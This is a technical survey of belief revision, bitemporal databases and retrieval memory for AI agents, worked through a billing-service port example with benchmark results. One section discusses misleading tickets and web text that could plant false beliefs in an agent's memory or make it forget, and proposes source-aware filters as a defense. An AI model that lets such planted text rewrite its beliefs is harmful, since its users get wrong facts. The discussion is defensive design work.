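If giving up B would not have led the agent to reject A, then an agent that learns A and then gives up B still believes A. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) reach a similar position from Darwiche and Pearl's arguments. The "admissible" operators they define never completely ignore the second-to-last input.

Konieczny and Pérez object to C2 with the example of an agent that knows nothing about a circuit. The agent learns in one message that the adder and the multiplier both work, and then learns that the adder doesn't. Because the second message contradicts the first as a whole, C2 requires the agent to forget that the multiplier works too. Jin and Thielscher defend the postulate by asking why learning A should reorder the worlds in which A is false. The objection seems stronger for anyone designing a memory, because C2's result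 in this example also violates the logician Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom, which says that revising beliefs about one topic should leave beliefs about unrelated topics alone. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and this axiom are inconsistent "in a strong sense", and conclude that iterated revision has no fully satisfactory solution within the AGM approach.

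The circuit problem is a good reason to store one fact per record. If a memory splits the message into two records and revises by each in turn, C2 no longer cancels both facts together, and the belief about the multiplier survives under Independence.

### What a store must save to have a ranking

A store that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ possible worlds, about a billion, which is too many to list in order in practice. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) compares four ways to save a ranking of these worlds: an explicit list, a sequence of formulas that describe the levels from the top down, a history of natural revisions, and a history of lexicographic revisions. All four can represent every possible ranking, and the lexicographic history is the most compact. *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) notes that some of these histories are still very long.

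An agent that logs every accepted message in order of arrival therefore already has a ranking, provided it adopts the lexicographic policy. To work out its current beliefs, it works backwards from the newest entry, keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. If the log reads "8000", "logs for 30 days", "8080", "not 8080", the agent keeps "not 8080", skips "8080", and keeps the other two, as C2 requires.

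A designer has to store rules like the one-port rule outside the log, as constraints on every world. If the rule is only the oldest entry in the log, then after the message of 10 June the agent keeps "8080" and also "8000", which is consistent with it. The agent then reaches the rule and discards it because it conflicts with the two entries together.

### A correction or a change in the world

C2 restored port 8000 because the June message turned out to be a mistake. If an engineer had instead moved billing off 8080, we would have no reason to think billing had gone back to 8000. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision, which takes in new information about an unchanged world, from update, which changes beliefs when the world changes, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in a 1992 volume edited by Gärdenfors.

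In their best-known example, either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and the light is too poor to tell which. In *Relevance in Belief Update*, Aravanis (2021) works through a version in which a robot has orders to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. The new sentence is "the book is not on the table". This doesn't contradict the old beliefs, so AGM's Vacuity requires adding it to them, and together they imply that the magazine is on the table. But nobody touched the magazine, so this conclusion is wrong if the magazine was on the floor before.

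Update treats each possible world separately. If the book was on the table, the robot moves it and both objects are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, nothing changes. The agent must allow for both results, so it believes that the book is not on the table and has no belief about whether the magazine is.

Closure, Success, Extensionality and Superexpansion hold for update (⋄) as they do for revision. The other postulates differ:

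| Revision | Update | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| If ¬A ∉ K, then K∗A = K+A | If A ∈ K, then K⋄A = K | Update need not keep every old belief that is compatible with A. |
| K∗A is consistent if A is | K⋄A is consistent only if both K and A are | Update cannot repair a contradictory store. |
| If ¬B ∉ K∗A, then (K∗A)+B ⊆ K∗(A∧B) | If B ∈ K⋄A and A ∈ K⋄B, then K⋄A = K⋄B. If K is complete, then K⋄(A∨B) ⊆ Cn((K⋄A) ∪ (K⋄B)) | Two weaker conditions replace Subexpansion, so a ranking may leave some worlds incomparable. |
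| One ranking for the whole of K | K⋄A = ⋂ (Cn(w)⋄A), for all worlds w compatible with a consistent K | Update changes each possible world separately. |

"Complete" means that K settles every question. These postulates do not guarantee the sensible answer about the magazine. Aravanis constructs an operator that satisfies all of them and still puts the magazine on the table, because the postulates allow that outcome to count as the closest one. Adding a version of Parikh's axiom removes the problem, because it requires an update to leave unchanged every part of a world that the new sentence doesn't concern.

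### Which operation fits which event

Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* argues against the natural conclusion that a moved service calls for update. Suppose somebody believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. Bob must have been in, so Alice wasn't, and now neither is. Update can't reach this conclusion because it handles each possible case separately. In the case where Alice is inside, "Bob is not in" is already true, so update keeps that case as a possibility.

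In Lang's analysis, update by A predicts the effect of the action "make A true" when the agent gets no feedback. A report that something has changed is an observation, which can also be evidence about the past. Revision can handle such reports if each sentence includes a time. Friedman and Halpern observed that revision requires the language to stay fixed, and a sentence with a time, such as "billing runs on 8000 in March", remains true however often the service moves.

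This fits the port example well. The store contains "port 8000 in March" and an assumption that ports stay the same unless something changes them, so the agent also expects port 8000 in June. The message adds "port 8080 from 1 June". Revision then drops the expectation about June and keeps the record about March. If the agent had moved the service itself with a command that returned no output, it could have relied only on its own prediction, and update would have been the right operation.

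A corrected mistake needs plain revision. "The file had a typo, billing was on 8008 all along" covers the same period as the March record and means that record was false from the start, so the store has to record it differently from a move. Preferences are harder because people often don't say whether they are reporting a change or correcting a mistake. "I've gone off coffee" reports a change, and "I never liked coffee" corrects the agent's notes, but "I drink tea" could be either. The current value is often the same on both readings, so an agent that only has to order a drink can leave the matter open. Aravanis notes that revision and update give the same result when the set of beliefs is complete and both use the same ranking. The difference matters when the agent's knowledge is incomplete or when somebody asks about the past.

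### When an agent should reject the newest input

So far the agent has believed every message. But AI agents read web pages, support tickets and the output of other programs, some of which is wrong or written to mislead them. If a ticket states that billing now runs on port 6666, the Success postulate requires the agent to believe it, so anyone who can give the agent text can change its beliefs.

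One might hope to make a weak source harmless by giving its messages little weight. Jin and Thielscher define an operator with such weights. Each world *w* has a rank k(*w*), where 0 is the most plausible, and each input A arrives with an evidence degree *m* > 0:

k′(*w*) = k(*w*) − min k(A) if A is true in *w*, and k(*w*) + *m* otherwise

Here min k(A) is the lowest rank among the worlds in which A is true. Suppose port 8000 has rank 0 and port 6666 has rank 3, and the agent receives a ticket that lists port 6666, with degree 1. Port 6666 drops to rank 0 and port 8000 rises to rank 1, so the agent believes the ticket. The low degree only makes the new belief easier to overturn later. The agent can reject a false claim only if its revision operator does not satisfy Success.

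The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of these "non-prioritized" operators, in which new information doesn't take priority just because it is new. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed, the agent has a set of core beliefs that no input may remove. The agent revises by new information A if A is consistent with the core beliefs, and otherwise ignores it. If the one-port rule is a core belief, "8080" can remove "8000" but not the rule. The agent still accepts "6666" from the false ticket, because it contradicts no core belief.

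Credibility-limited revision filters the inputs themselves. For a set C of credible sentences,

K?A = K∗A if A ∈ C, and K?A = K otherwise.

This definition treats credibility as a property of a sentence, but an agent may have good reason to accept "billing runs on 8080" from the deployment log and not from an anonymous ticket. A memory system therefore has to evaluate each sentence together with its source, which it can do only if it recorded the source when it received the text. The source label should name the origin of the text rather than the channel, because a search tool can work perfectly and still return a page full of false claims.

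Semi-revision of a belief base adds the new sentence and then restores consistency, like external revision, but it may drop the new sentence instead of an older one. Every record in the store therefore needs a comparable trust value, because the choice is between old records and the new one. In selective revision, the agent accepts only part of an input, for instance the port number in a ticket but not the claim that the health check is obsolete. An attacker may also write text meant to make an agent forget something. Shielded contraction guards against this by making some beliefs impossible to retract.

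An agent can safely record that a source made a claim, whether or not it accepts the claim. "A ticket of 10 June gives the port as 6666" is true even if the port is wrong. Keeping such reports lets the agent reconsider a rejected claim when a better source confirms it. Jin and Thielscher's operator adds up the evidence degrees of repeated inputs, which they consider appropriate for independent sources. Ten web pages that copy one error aren't independent, so an agent that counts them separately is easy to fool.

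A filter that compares only how much each source is trusted can also preserve an error. If the March file is trusted more than any chat message, the agent will reject the engineer's report and keep calling port 8000. A reliable record from March isn't evidence of which port is in use in June, so the agent should use trust only to choose between claims about the same period.

Trust scores are themselves guesses. *From Doyle to AGM* found a lack of guidance for ordering beliefs, and the same problem applies to sources, so a score of 0.7 for "internal wiki" is hard to justify. But a store without scores also relies on a guess. Under "newest wins", the latest record is trusted most, which is about the worst guess available when strangers can write to the agent. The operators mostly need an order rather than exact numbers, and a coarse order that ranks the user above the company's own systems,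 and those systems above the open web, is easier to defend. A record's source, unlike its score, is a matter of fact. If the store keeps its sources and its log, a designer who changes the order can run the log again. This works only to the extent that the source labels are genuine, because a forged label defeats every one of these operators.

### Why no operator serves all cases

Suppose an agent believes "billing runs on 8000" and then reads "billing runs on 8080". If the message corrects a typo, the agent should conclude that the service was never on 8000. If the message reports a move, the agent should keep 8000 for the period before the move. If the message comes from an anonymous ticket, the agent should perhaps change nothing. The old belief and the new sentence are the same in all three cases, so an operator that receives only those two inputs must give the same result each time and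 be wrong in at least two cases. Katsuno and Mendelzon likewise concluded that no single set of postulates is adequate for every application.

A memory designer therefore has to choose an operation for each kind of input. Revision with a ranking suits corrections, but it needs a log or some other record of earlier states. Revision over dated sentences is the best choice for reported changes, while update is for the unobserved effects of the agent's own actions. Untrusted text requires a non-prioritized operator and a record of sources. The same agent may need all of these, and in most agents the language model would have to decide which kind of input each message is. An operator with proven properties can therefore still give the wrong result if the model misreads the message.

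## How databases record when a fact holds and when it was learned

To revise dated sentences, an agent needs a store that keeps the dates. Database researchers faced the same need with personnel files, where a promotion takes effect on one day and is entered on another. By the early 1980s they had proposed many ways to handle this, with inconsistent names and definitions. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) replaced these with terms that researchers still use. Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world. Transaction time is the period during which a record is current in the database. People may correct a valid time when they learn more, but the database sets transaction times itself, and nobody may alter them afterwards.

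Their example is a university's staff list. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the promotion was not entered in the database until 15 December. Tom joined on 5 December. If someone asks for Merrie's rank when Tom arrived, the database as it stood on 10 December gives "associate", which is what a user would have read at the time. The database as it stood on 20 December gives "full", which is the rank she actually held when Tom arrived.

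A database that records neither valid time (when a fact holds) nor transaction time (when the fact was entered) loses its past state whenever someone edits it. A database that records only transaction time can show any past state of its own records, but it cannot express that Merrie's promotion took effect two weeks before anyone entered it. One that records only valid time keeps the best current account of the past, but no record of the errors that have been corrected. Snodgrass and Ahn argued for recording both times, a design now called bitemporal.

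Names for the two times still vary. *Temporal Databases*, a 2019 PGCon conference talk, lists five pairs, including "actual time" and "record time". The SQL standard uses "application time" and "system time". *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026), which presents a graph memory built on the PostgreSQL database, calls transaction time "belief time", a good description of its role in an agent.

### Periods that include their start and exclude their end

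Databases usually write both times as closed-open periods. The period [3 March, 1 June) includes 3 March and excludes 1 June. The PostgreSQL wiki explains that this lets consecutive records for one thing fit together without special treatment. If port 8000 holds for [3 March, 1 June) and port 8080 from 1 June onwards, each day from 3 March onwards has exactly one port. If both ends were inclusive, the first period would have to end on 31 May, and switching from dates to hours would open a gap of almost a day.

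A fact with no recorded end has an open upper bound, which Snodgrass and Ahn write as ∞. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) uses an empty field (NULL) instead. The SQL standard doesn't allow that, because both columns of a period must have a value (Illuminated Computing, *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features*, 2019). Designers who follow the standard therefore use a distant date such as 31 December 9999.

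### The port example as rows

Suppose the agent read the configuration file on 3 March. The file doesn't state how long the service had used port 8000, so the agent takes the date of reading as the start. On 10 June it learns that the service has been on port 8080 since 1 June. On 20 June an engineer checks the deployment log and tells the agent that the move actually happened on 25 May. The store then contains five rows for the key (billing service, port):

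| Row | Port | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8000 | 3 March | ∞ | 3 March | 10 June |
| 2 | 8000 | 3 March | 1 June | 10 June | 20 June |
| 3 | 8080 | 1 June | ∞ | 10 June | 20 June |
| 4 | 8000 | 3 March | 25 May | 20 June | ∞ |
| 5 | 8080 | 25 May | ∞ | 20 June | ∞ |

When the message of 10 June reports the change, the store closes the transaction time of row 1, because it no longer records the port as 8000 with no end date. Row 2 records port 8000 with a valid time that ends on 1 June, and row 3 adds the new port. The valid time in row 1 stays open to preserve a record of what the agent used to believe.

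The message of 20 June is a correction, because nothing happened to the service that day. It closes the transaction times of rows 2 and 3. Rows 4 and 5 replace those rows and move the boundary a week earlier.

Changes and corrections both close transaction times, but they add different replacement rows. After a change, a current row (one with ∞ in the last column) still gives the old value for the time before the change. After a correction, no current row repeats the mistaken claim, here that the service ran on port 8000 between 25 May and 1 June. In the simplest case, a typo, if the file should have listed port 8008 all along, the store would close row 1 and add one row with 8008 and the same valid period, so no current row would mention 8000.

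To find what was true on 28 May, a query selects the current row whose valid period contains that date. This is row 5, which gives port 8080. To find what the agent believed on 12 June, a query selects the rows whose transaction time contains 12 June. These are rows 2 and 3, so the agent believed that the service had been on port 8000 until 1 June and on 8080 since then. Of these two rows, the one whose valid period contains 28 May gives what the agent believed on 12 June about 28 May, which was port 8000. If the agent wrote a report on 12 June about an outage on 28 May, this belief explains why the report names the wrong port.

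Without row 2, a query about April would return no current row, although nobody has doubted that the port was 8000 then. The update operation in Niksarli and Baheti's store omits such a row and writes only the new value.

### What SQL:2011 and PostgreSQL provide

The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard database language, included both times. Snodgrass's page at the University of Arizona matches its terms to the older ones: an "application-time period table" is essentially a valid-time table, and a "system-versioned table" is essentially a transaction-time table. A designer declares a PERIOD over two date columns and can choose any name for it except SYSTEM_TIME, which switches on system versioning. One table can have both kinds of period. In such a table, the question of what the agent believed on 12 June about 28 May looks like this:

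```
SELECT port
FROM service_ports FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-06-12 12:00:00'
WHERE service = 'billing'
  AND valid_from <= DATE '2026-05-28'
  AND valid_to > DATE '2026-05-28';
```

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, supports only part of this. For valid time, version 18 added a WITHOUT OVERLAPS clause for primary keys and unique constraints, and a PERIOD clause for foreign keys. The PostgreSQL wiki describes support for application time and system time as still in progress, so a designer who wants transaction times has to maintain them with triggers, code that the database runs at every write.

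The standard also has a command, FOR PORTION OF, that changes a fact for part of its valid period and automatically writes rows for the rest of the period. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) tried it on a test version with a racing driver's contract for 2007–2013. One command changed the team's name from 2010 onwards, and the database shortened the old row and added a new one. The developers withdrew the command in September 2026, before version 19 came out on 19 November, because one change could vanish without an error when two people changed the same contract at the same time. The release notes from PostgreSQL (2026) list functions that subtract one range from another and return the remaining pieces, so a program can work out the leftover periods and write the rows itself.

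### One value at each instant

Applied to a store with history, the one-port rule would make March's port conflict with June's. The version with dates is:

If service *s* runs on port *x* at instant *v*, and service *s* runs on port *y* at instant *v*, then *x* = *y*.

In other words, a key has at most one value at every instant. This rule is the temporal form of the AGM postulate of Consistency. Each row that was current at a given transaction time can be read as a statement about the service's port at every instant in the row's valid period. If two of these rows give different ports and their valid periods overlap, they can't both be true under the rule. If no two rows conflict in this way, they can all be true together, because the service can have the port its row gives at each instant a row covers, and any port at other instants. For keys like this one, with no other rules in play, the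 store is therefore consistent exactly when no two current rows with the same key and different values have overlapping valid periods. Comparing dates is enough to check this.

Two closed-open periods *a* and *b* share an instant exactly when each starts before the other ends:

*a*.from < *b*.to and *b*.from < *a*.to

The computer scientist James Allen distinguished thirteen ways two periods can be related. The periods share an instant in nine of them, as Wang (2026) notes in *TOKI*, a proposal for resolving contradictions in agent memory. Wang counts two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation, different objects, and valid periods that share an instant.

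| Relation of *a* to *b* (converse) | Condition | Shared instant? |
|---|---|---|
| Before (after) | *a* ends before *b* starts | No |
| Meets (met by) | *a* ends exactly when *b* starts | No |
| Overlaps (overlapped by) | *a* starts first, *b* starts before *a* ends, *b* ends last | Yes |
| Starts (started by) | Same start, *a* ends first | Yes |
| During (contains) | *a* starts after *b* and ends before it | Yes |
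| Finishes (finished by) | Same end, *a* starts later | Yes |
| Equals | Same start and same end | Yes |

Allen's "overlaps" is narrower than the everyday word, which covers all nine relations in which two intervals share an instant. Rows 4 and 5 of the port table "meet", meaning one ends when the other starts, so they don't conflict. Row 3 "finishes" row 1 because both have an open end and row 3 starts later. News of a change usually produces this pattern, so a store that tested only for Allen's "overlaps" would miss most of its conflicts.

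Rows 1 and 3 still don't violate the rule, because the database never held both as current. A constraint therefore has to take transaction time into account. If all five rows are in one table, a ban on overlapping valid periods would reject rows 2 and 3. The designer can keep the current rows in a separate table with its own constraint, or forbid only pairs of rows that overlap in both valid time and transaction time.

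The commit message in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* (2024) explains that WITHOUT OVERLAPS checks for rows with equal keys and overlapping periods. It doesn't compare the rows' other values, so it rejects a second row even if that row repeats the same value for the same dates. An earlier version allowed duplicates with empty periods, because an empty period doesn't overlap anything, including another empty period.

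A constraint like this guarantees Consistency, but it does not carry out a revision. If the program tries to add row 3 while row 1 is still current, the database rejects row 3, so the agent doesn't learn the new port, which violates Success. To satisfy both postulates, the program has to close row 1, write row 2 and add row 3 in a single transaction, so that the database accepts all the steps or none. This order follows the Levi identity. The agent also loses little, because it gives up only the claim about the time from 1 June onwards.

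### Where the dates go wrong

These guarantees depend on correct dates, and agents get most of their dates from ordinary text. Suppose the agent comes across a wiki page on 25 June that was written in April and lists port 8000. Under "latest write wins", one of four strategies that Wang finds in production systems, 8000 becomes the current port again. Valid time prevents this only if the store treats the page as evidence about April, in which case it agrees with row 4 and nothing changes. If the store instead dates each fact from the day the agent read it, the page can't be distinguished from a report that the port has changed again. Niksarli and Baheti use the date of the conversation, which works for "I moved house today" but not for "I moved house in January".

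Rajah's system resolves conflicts in favor of the later document. Whoever runs it supplies the documents in order of publication, for example by financial year. This is more reliable than using the order in which an agent reads them, but somebody has to know the right order, and an old page that turns up late still needs separate handling. Publication order also fails for texts about the past. A July report on the May outage might mention that billing "was on port 8000" in early May, and the system would treat that as the current port even if billing had moved since.

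Rajah relies on document order because prose rarely states when a fact held. The system records a valid period only if the text gives one. It treats undated facts as valid at all times, because otherwise they would drop out of every query about a particular date. But if two undated facts give different ports for the same service, both count as valid at all times, so valid time can't help to choose between them.

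It is harder to find out when a fact stopped holding than when it started. An open end in the table means only that nobody has recorded an end, but a query treats the fact as continuing indefinitely. Row 5 gives port 8080 for a date in 2040, and it would look the same whether someone confirmed the port yesterday or nobody has checked it for two years. It is therefore worth adding a third date to each record to show when the agent last confirmed the fact.

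Wrong dates can do more damage than missing ones. Suppose the June message gives the date of the move as "1/6", and the language model reads this as 6 January. The valid period of port 8080 then covers all of row 1, so the program closes row 1 and keeps none of it. The agent now believes that billing was not on 8000 at any time since 3 March. The database raises no error, because no two current rows overlap. Rajah's system discards vague expressions such as "later", on the view that a wrong date is worse than none. A correct but incomplete date can also mislead, because the system fills in the missing parts to compare dates. It therefore places "1625" before June 1625, whatever month the author meant.

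Many facts expire without any announcement. If somebody knows the end date in advance, the store can record it, as when an entry of 25 February 1984 in Snodgrass and Ahn's staff list gave Mike's departure as 1 March. But usually nobody tells the agent that a temporary workaround is no longer necessary or that a colleague has changed teams, and a revision operator cannot correct the old belief without a new sentence as input. In the port example, the agent's record was wrong for sixteen days, from 25 May to 10 June, although the first message suggested only nine. A review date for each type of fact would limit how long a record stays wrong, provided that the agent checks overdue facts before using them, but someone still has to guess how long a port number or a job title usually lasts.

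### A duty to erase

Bitemporal stores keep everything, but the law sometimes requires deletion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, the delete operation closes both periods of the active version and physically removes nothing. A deleted fact about a person no longer appears in the current view, but its text stays in the store, and a query about an earlier date can still return it. In belief revision theory, this would still count as a successful contraction.

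Real erasure has to remove the closed rows too, along with any copies and backups. The agent then can't show what it believed about that person, even if somebody later asks why it acted as it did. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a compromise for its agent memory, a "forget" operation that leaves an audit entry with as little data as possible. An auditor can see that an erasure took place but can't recover the lost belief. I expect no database design to satisfy both demands fully, because the same content would have to be both erased and available. Designers can at least keep personal data apart from other records, so that erasing a person's details doesn't also erase the history of the company's ports.

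### Detecting conflicts and revising conclusions

Time stamps show whether two values hold at the same time, but a database needs other information to determine whether they are incompatible. In Wang's main example, a patient, Alice, is recorded as taking penicillin and later amoxicillin. The definition counts these facts as contradictory if their periods overlap, but a patient can take two drugs at once, just as Ana can speak two languages. A message such as "nothing listens on 8000 any more" presents another problem, because it gives no new value for the key and so the database has nothing to compare with the old row.

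Adding time stamps doesn't update conclusions either. The health check advice has its own key and open-ended valid period, so closing row 1 doesn't change it, and the store still satisfies the temporal rule.

A similar error can occur when a program answers a question by searching linked records. Rajah warns that if the program removes superseded links only after following them, a record it reached through one of those links may stay in the result and look current. Rajah's system therefore checks the dates at each step of the search.

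For stored conclusions, the temporal foreign keys in PostgreSQL 18 come closest to a remedy. An ordinary foreign key requires a row to refer to an existing row in another table. With the PERIOD clause, the rows referred to must also cover the referring row's whole valid period. If the designer makes the health check advice refer to the record of port 8000, the database blocks any attempt to end that record on 1 June while the advice continues. The program still has to shorten or replace the advice itself, because the commit message in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* lists automatic responses, such as passing a change on to the dependent row, as not yet supported. The database can also enforce the link only if somebody recorded in March that the advice depended on the port.

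## Memory that retrieves text by similarity

The simplest kind of agent memory has no revision step. The program appends each observation to the store and answers questions by similarity search, returning the *k* records whose embeddings *d* are closest to the question's embedding *q*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. According to Du, retrieval memories for agents still work this way by default, often with keyword search and date filters added. Yang and colleagues list four basic memory operations (write, read, update and delete), and this design uses only write and read.

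### Expansion without contraction

Adding a sentence A to the store S gives

S ∗ A = S ∪ {A}

This is expansion without the contraction that precedes it in the Levi identity. The program also never marks a record as superseded, so the current view is the whole store. Success, Inclusion and Vacuity hold for this view because the program adds only the new record and removes nothing. Consistency fails once the store contains "8000", "8080" and the one-port rule.

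The model sees only the retrieved context, and the results there are different. Suppose somebody asks on 10 June, "Which port does the billing service run on?" The similarities in this table are invented:

| Record | Date | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The billing service runs on port 8000 | 3 March | 0.86 |
| The payroll service runs on port 7000 | 20 April | 0.74 |
| The health check should call port 8000 | 3 March | 0.71 |
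| Moved billing-svc to 8080 on 1 June | 10 June | 0.64 |
| The company keeps its logs for 30 days | 5 February | 0.20 |

With *k* = 3, the model receives only the first three records, which don't include the new port, so Success fails in the retrieved context. If the engineer had written "The billing service has run on port 8080 since 1 June", the similarity might have been 0.85, which would have ranked the message second. Both messages report the same fact, so Extensionality requires them to have the same effect, but only the reworded one would reach the model.

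Vacuity can fail too. If the agent adds "The wiki lists the billing service's port", with a similarity of 0.80, the new record pushes the health check advice out of the top three even though it conflicts with nothing. Inclusion still holds, at least for a fixed question and an exact search, because adding a record can displace others from the results but can't bring other records into them.

Murshed measured how often this happens with 468 real facts that had changed at least once. The most similar record gave the current value for 46.4% of the questions, gave an outdated value for 53.0%, and concerned the wrong fact for 0.6%. The current value was among the top five records for 98.5%. When Murshed made every later statement use a short name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the current value came first for only 11.1% of the questions and was in the top five for 89.1%.

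The wording of a question also affects the results, although AGM has no postulate for questions. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that spelling errors cut the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6% on one set of questions with keyword search, and that embedding search also did substantially worse. Part of that drop may come from how the model itself reads the misspelt question. Du mentions two remedies, letting a model rewrite the question before the search or searching with several versions and merging the results. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that commercial systems retrieved partly different websites even when the same prompt was run twice, with an overlap of 0.40 to 0.74.

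### MemStrata: a rule for retiring old values

A program could try to use similarity when it writes to memory. A new record that closely resembles a stored one probably either repeats or contradicts it, so the program could drop one of the two. This works only if the program can use similarity to distinguish repeats from contradictions.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. In 32 pairs the second statement repeated the first, in 22 it contradicted it, in 22 it added detail and in 22 it was about something else. Similarity separated the repeats from all the other pairs with an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen repeat scores higher than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. (The paper's abstract gives 0.59 as the figure for contradictions against duplicates, but the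 calibration compared duplicates with everything else.)

Contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original than repeats were (0.812 against 0.800). This is plausible, because changing 8000 to 8080 alters one word while rephrasing a sentence alters several, but a difference of 0.012 on so few pairs proves little. The overlap between the two groups is better evidence. Yadav's counts imply that a threshold of 0.80 would let through 13 of the 32 repeats and 12 of the 22 contradictions. Even at the best threshold, a third of the pairs that passed were not repeats.

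MemStrata, Yadav's memory system, therefore does not use similarity to determine which records to replace. A language model turns each statement into a triple, such as (billing service, port, 8080). If an active record has the same subject and relation as the new triple but a different object, ordinary code ends the old record's validity period and links that record to the new one. Searches cover only active records. Yadav says that the rule needs no language model, which is true of comparing triples but not of extracting them.

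Yadav compared MemStrata with plain similarity retrieval on two sets of unchanging facts and four sets in which each fact changed once. The accuracies below are from runs where the model could decline to answer. The last two columns show how often the model gave the outdated value, first when it could decline and then when it had to answer.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, MemStrata | Stale answers, plain | Stale answers, MemStrata |
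|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project facts (unchanging) | 50 | 86% | 82% | – | – |
| Long dialogue (unchanging) | 30 | 30% | 30% | – | – |
| Code changes | 30 | 43% | 100% | 10% / 40% | 3% / 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 25% | 100% | 5% / 35% | 0% / 0% |
| Dependency versions | 20 | 20% | 100% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| API details | 20 | 40% | 95% | 30% / 35% | 0% / 0% |

Much of the accuracy gap comes from questions the model declined to answer. With plain retrieval, it attempted only 6 of the 20 questions about configuration values. When it had to answer, its accuracy on the four changing sets was 63–85% with plain retrieval and 93–100% with MemStrata. Yadav attributes the low stale rate for dependency versions to lucky guessing, since the higher version number is usually the newer one.

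Yadav ran two ablations, which are tests with part of the system removed or altered. The first switched off the rule and kept every statement. Mean accuracy on the changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain retrieval, and the share of attempted answers with made-up content rose from 4% to 25%. The second kept the rule but merged near-duplicates and gave the model bare triples instead of the original sentences. Accuracy fell to 62% on project facts and 13% on the dialogue. Yadav didn't test these two changes separately, so it's unclear how much each one lowered accuracy, but merging violates Relevance because it deletes records that play no part in any conflict.

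The tests favor the rule because each changing fact has a single value in a fixed template. On the code changes, the extractor produced matching keys for about 97% of the pairs. On another test, with facts embedded in free prose, it did so for about 44%, and MemStrata scored 62% against 74% for retrieval with a reranker. This result is probably a better guide to ordinary notes, since an agent has to extract facts before it can apply the rule, but Yadav left the test out of the main results because it measures extraction rather than the rule. The test sets are also small, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the answers, a 3-billion-parameter model graded them, and Yadav has a commercial interest in the system.

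### Recency, reranking and relevance checks

Designers often try to repair retrieval without any keys, most cheaply by adding age to the score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses

score = α cos(*q*, *d*) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age/*h*)

with α = 0.7, a half-life *h* of 14 days, and age counted from the newest record in the store. In the port example, the message of 10 June scores 0.75 on the day it arrives and the March record scores 0.60, so the new port comes first. Three weeks later, if the agent has gone on adding records, the message has dropped to 0.55 and the March record is still at 0.60. The old port leads again, because the bonus for recency has faded and the difference in wording hasn't.

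Sorting a shortlist by date avoids the fading. In Murshed's test, age weighting put the current value first for 78.4% of the questions, and taking the newer of the two most similar records did so for 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, however, the second method was right only 53.3% of the time, because a shortlist of two can't hold every version. When Murshed shuffled the dates, both methods did only about as well as plain similarity. Both also leave the old value in the context, where it can still mislead the model.

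Preferring new text does harm when the fact hasn't changed. An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FRESCO* with old and new versions of Wikipedia pages, using mean average precision, a score that rises as the right passage ranks higher. A method that considers recency as well as relevance raised the score from 62.4 to 77.8 on changing facts but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on unchanging ones. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) sorted retrieved records purely by order of arrival. The model then attempted only 72 of 130 questions about software changes, probably because recent records on other subjects had crowded out the relevant one.

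A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each candidate record and scores the pair. It judges relevance better than comparing embeddings does, but both port records are relevant. An and colleagues gave 19 rerankers passages with timestamps. Of the wrong passages that a reranker placed above the right one, 84–98% were obsolete, depending on the reranker and the type of question. That share partly reflects how many obsolete passages were among the candidates. Instructions tuned to favour recent evidence raised one reranker's score from 62.4 to 79.2 on changing facts and lowered it by 1.5 points on unchanging ones. In Yadav's test with 130 software changes, however, a reranker instructed to favour recent statements gave 59.2% accuracy, slightly below the 61.5% of plain retrieval.

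Asking a model whether each record is relevant runs into the same problem. Yadav's June paper tested such a check on a version of the memory that used similarity and a model's judgement to spot contradictions. The rate of stale answers was 25–57% with the check and 25–60% without it, while retrieval time rose from two seconds to about 16. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that filtering by a model did not improve GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when the only distracting text was outdated (62.5%, against 64.6% without a filter). When the documents included fabricated ones with suspicious web addresses, filtering raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%.

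*MoM* (2026) asks the model the more useful question of whether two similar retrieved messages with different dates give different values for the attribute in question. If the model answers yes, the program drops the earlier message. This amounts to a contraction at reading time, and it is only as reliable as the model's answers and the dates.

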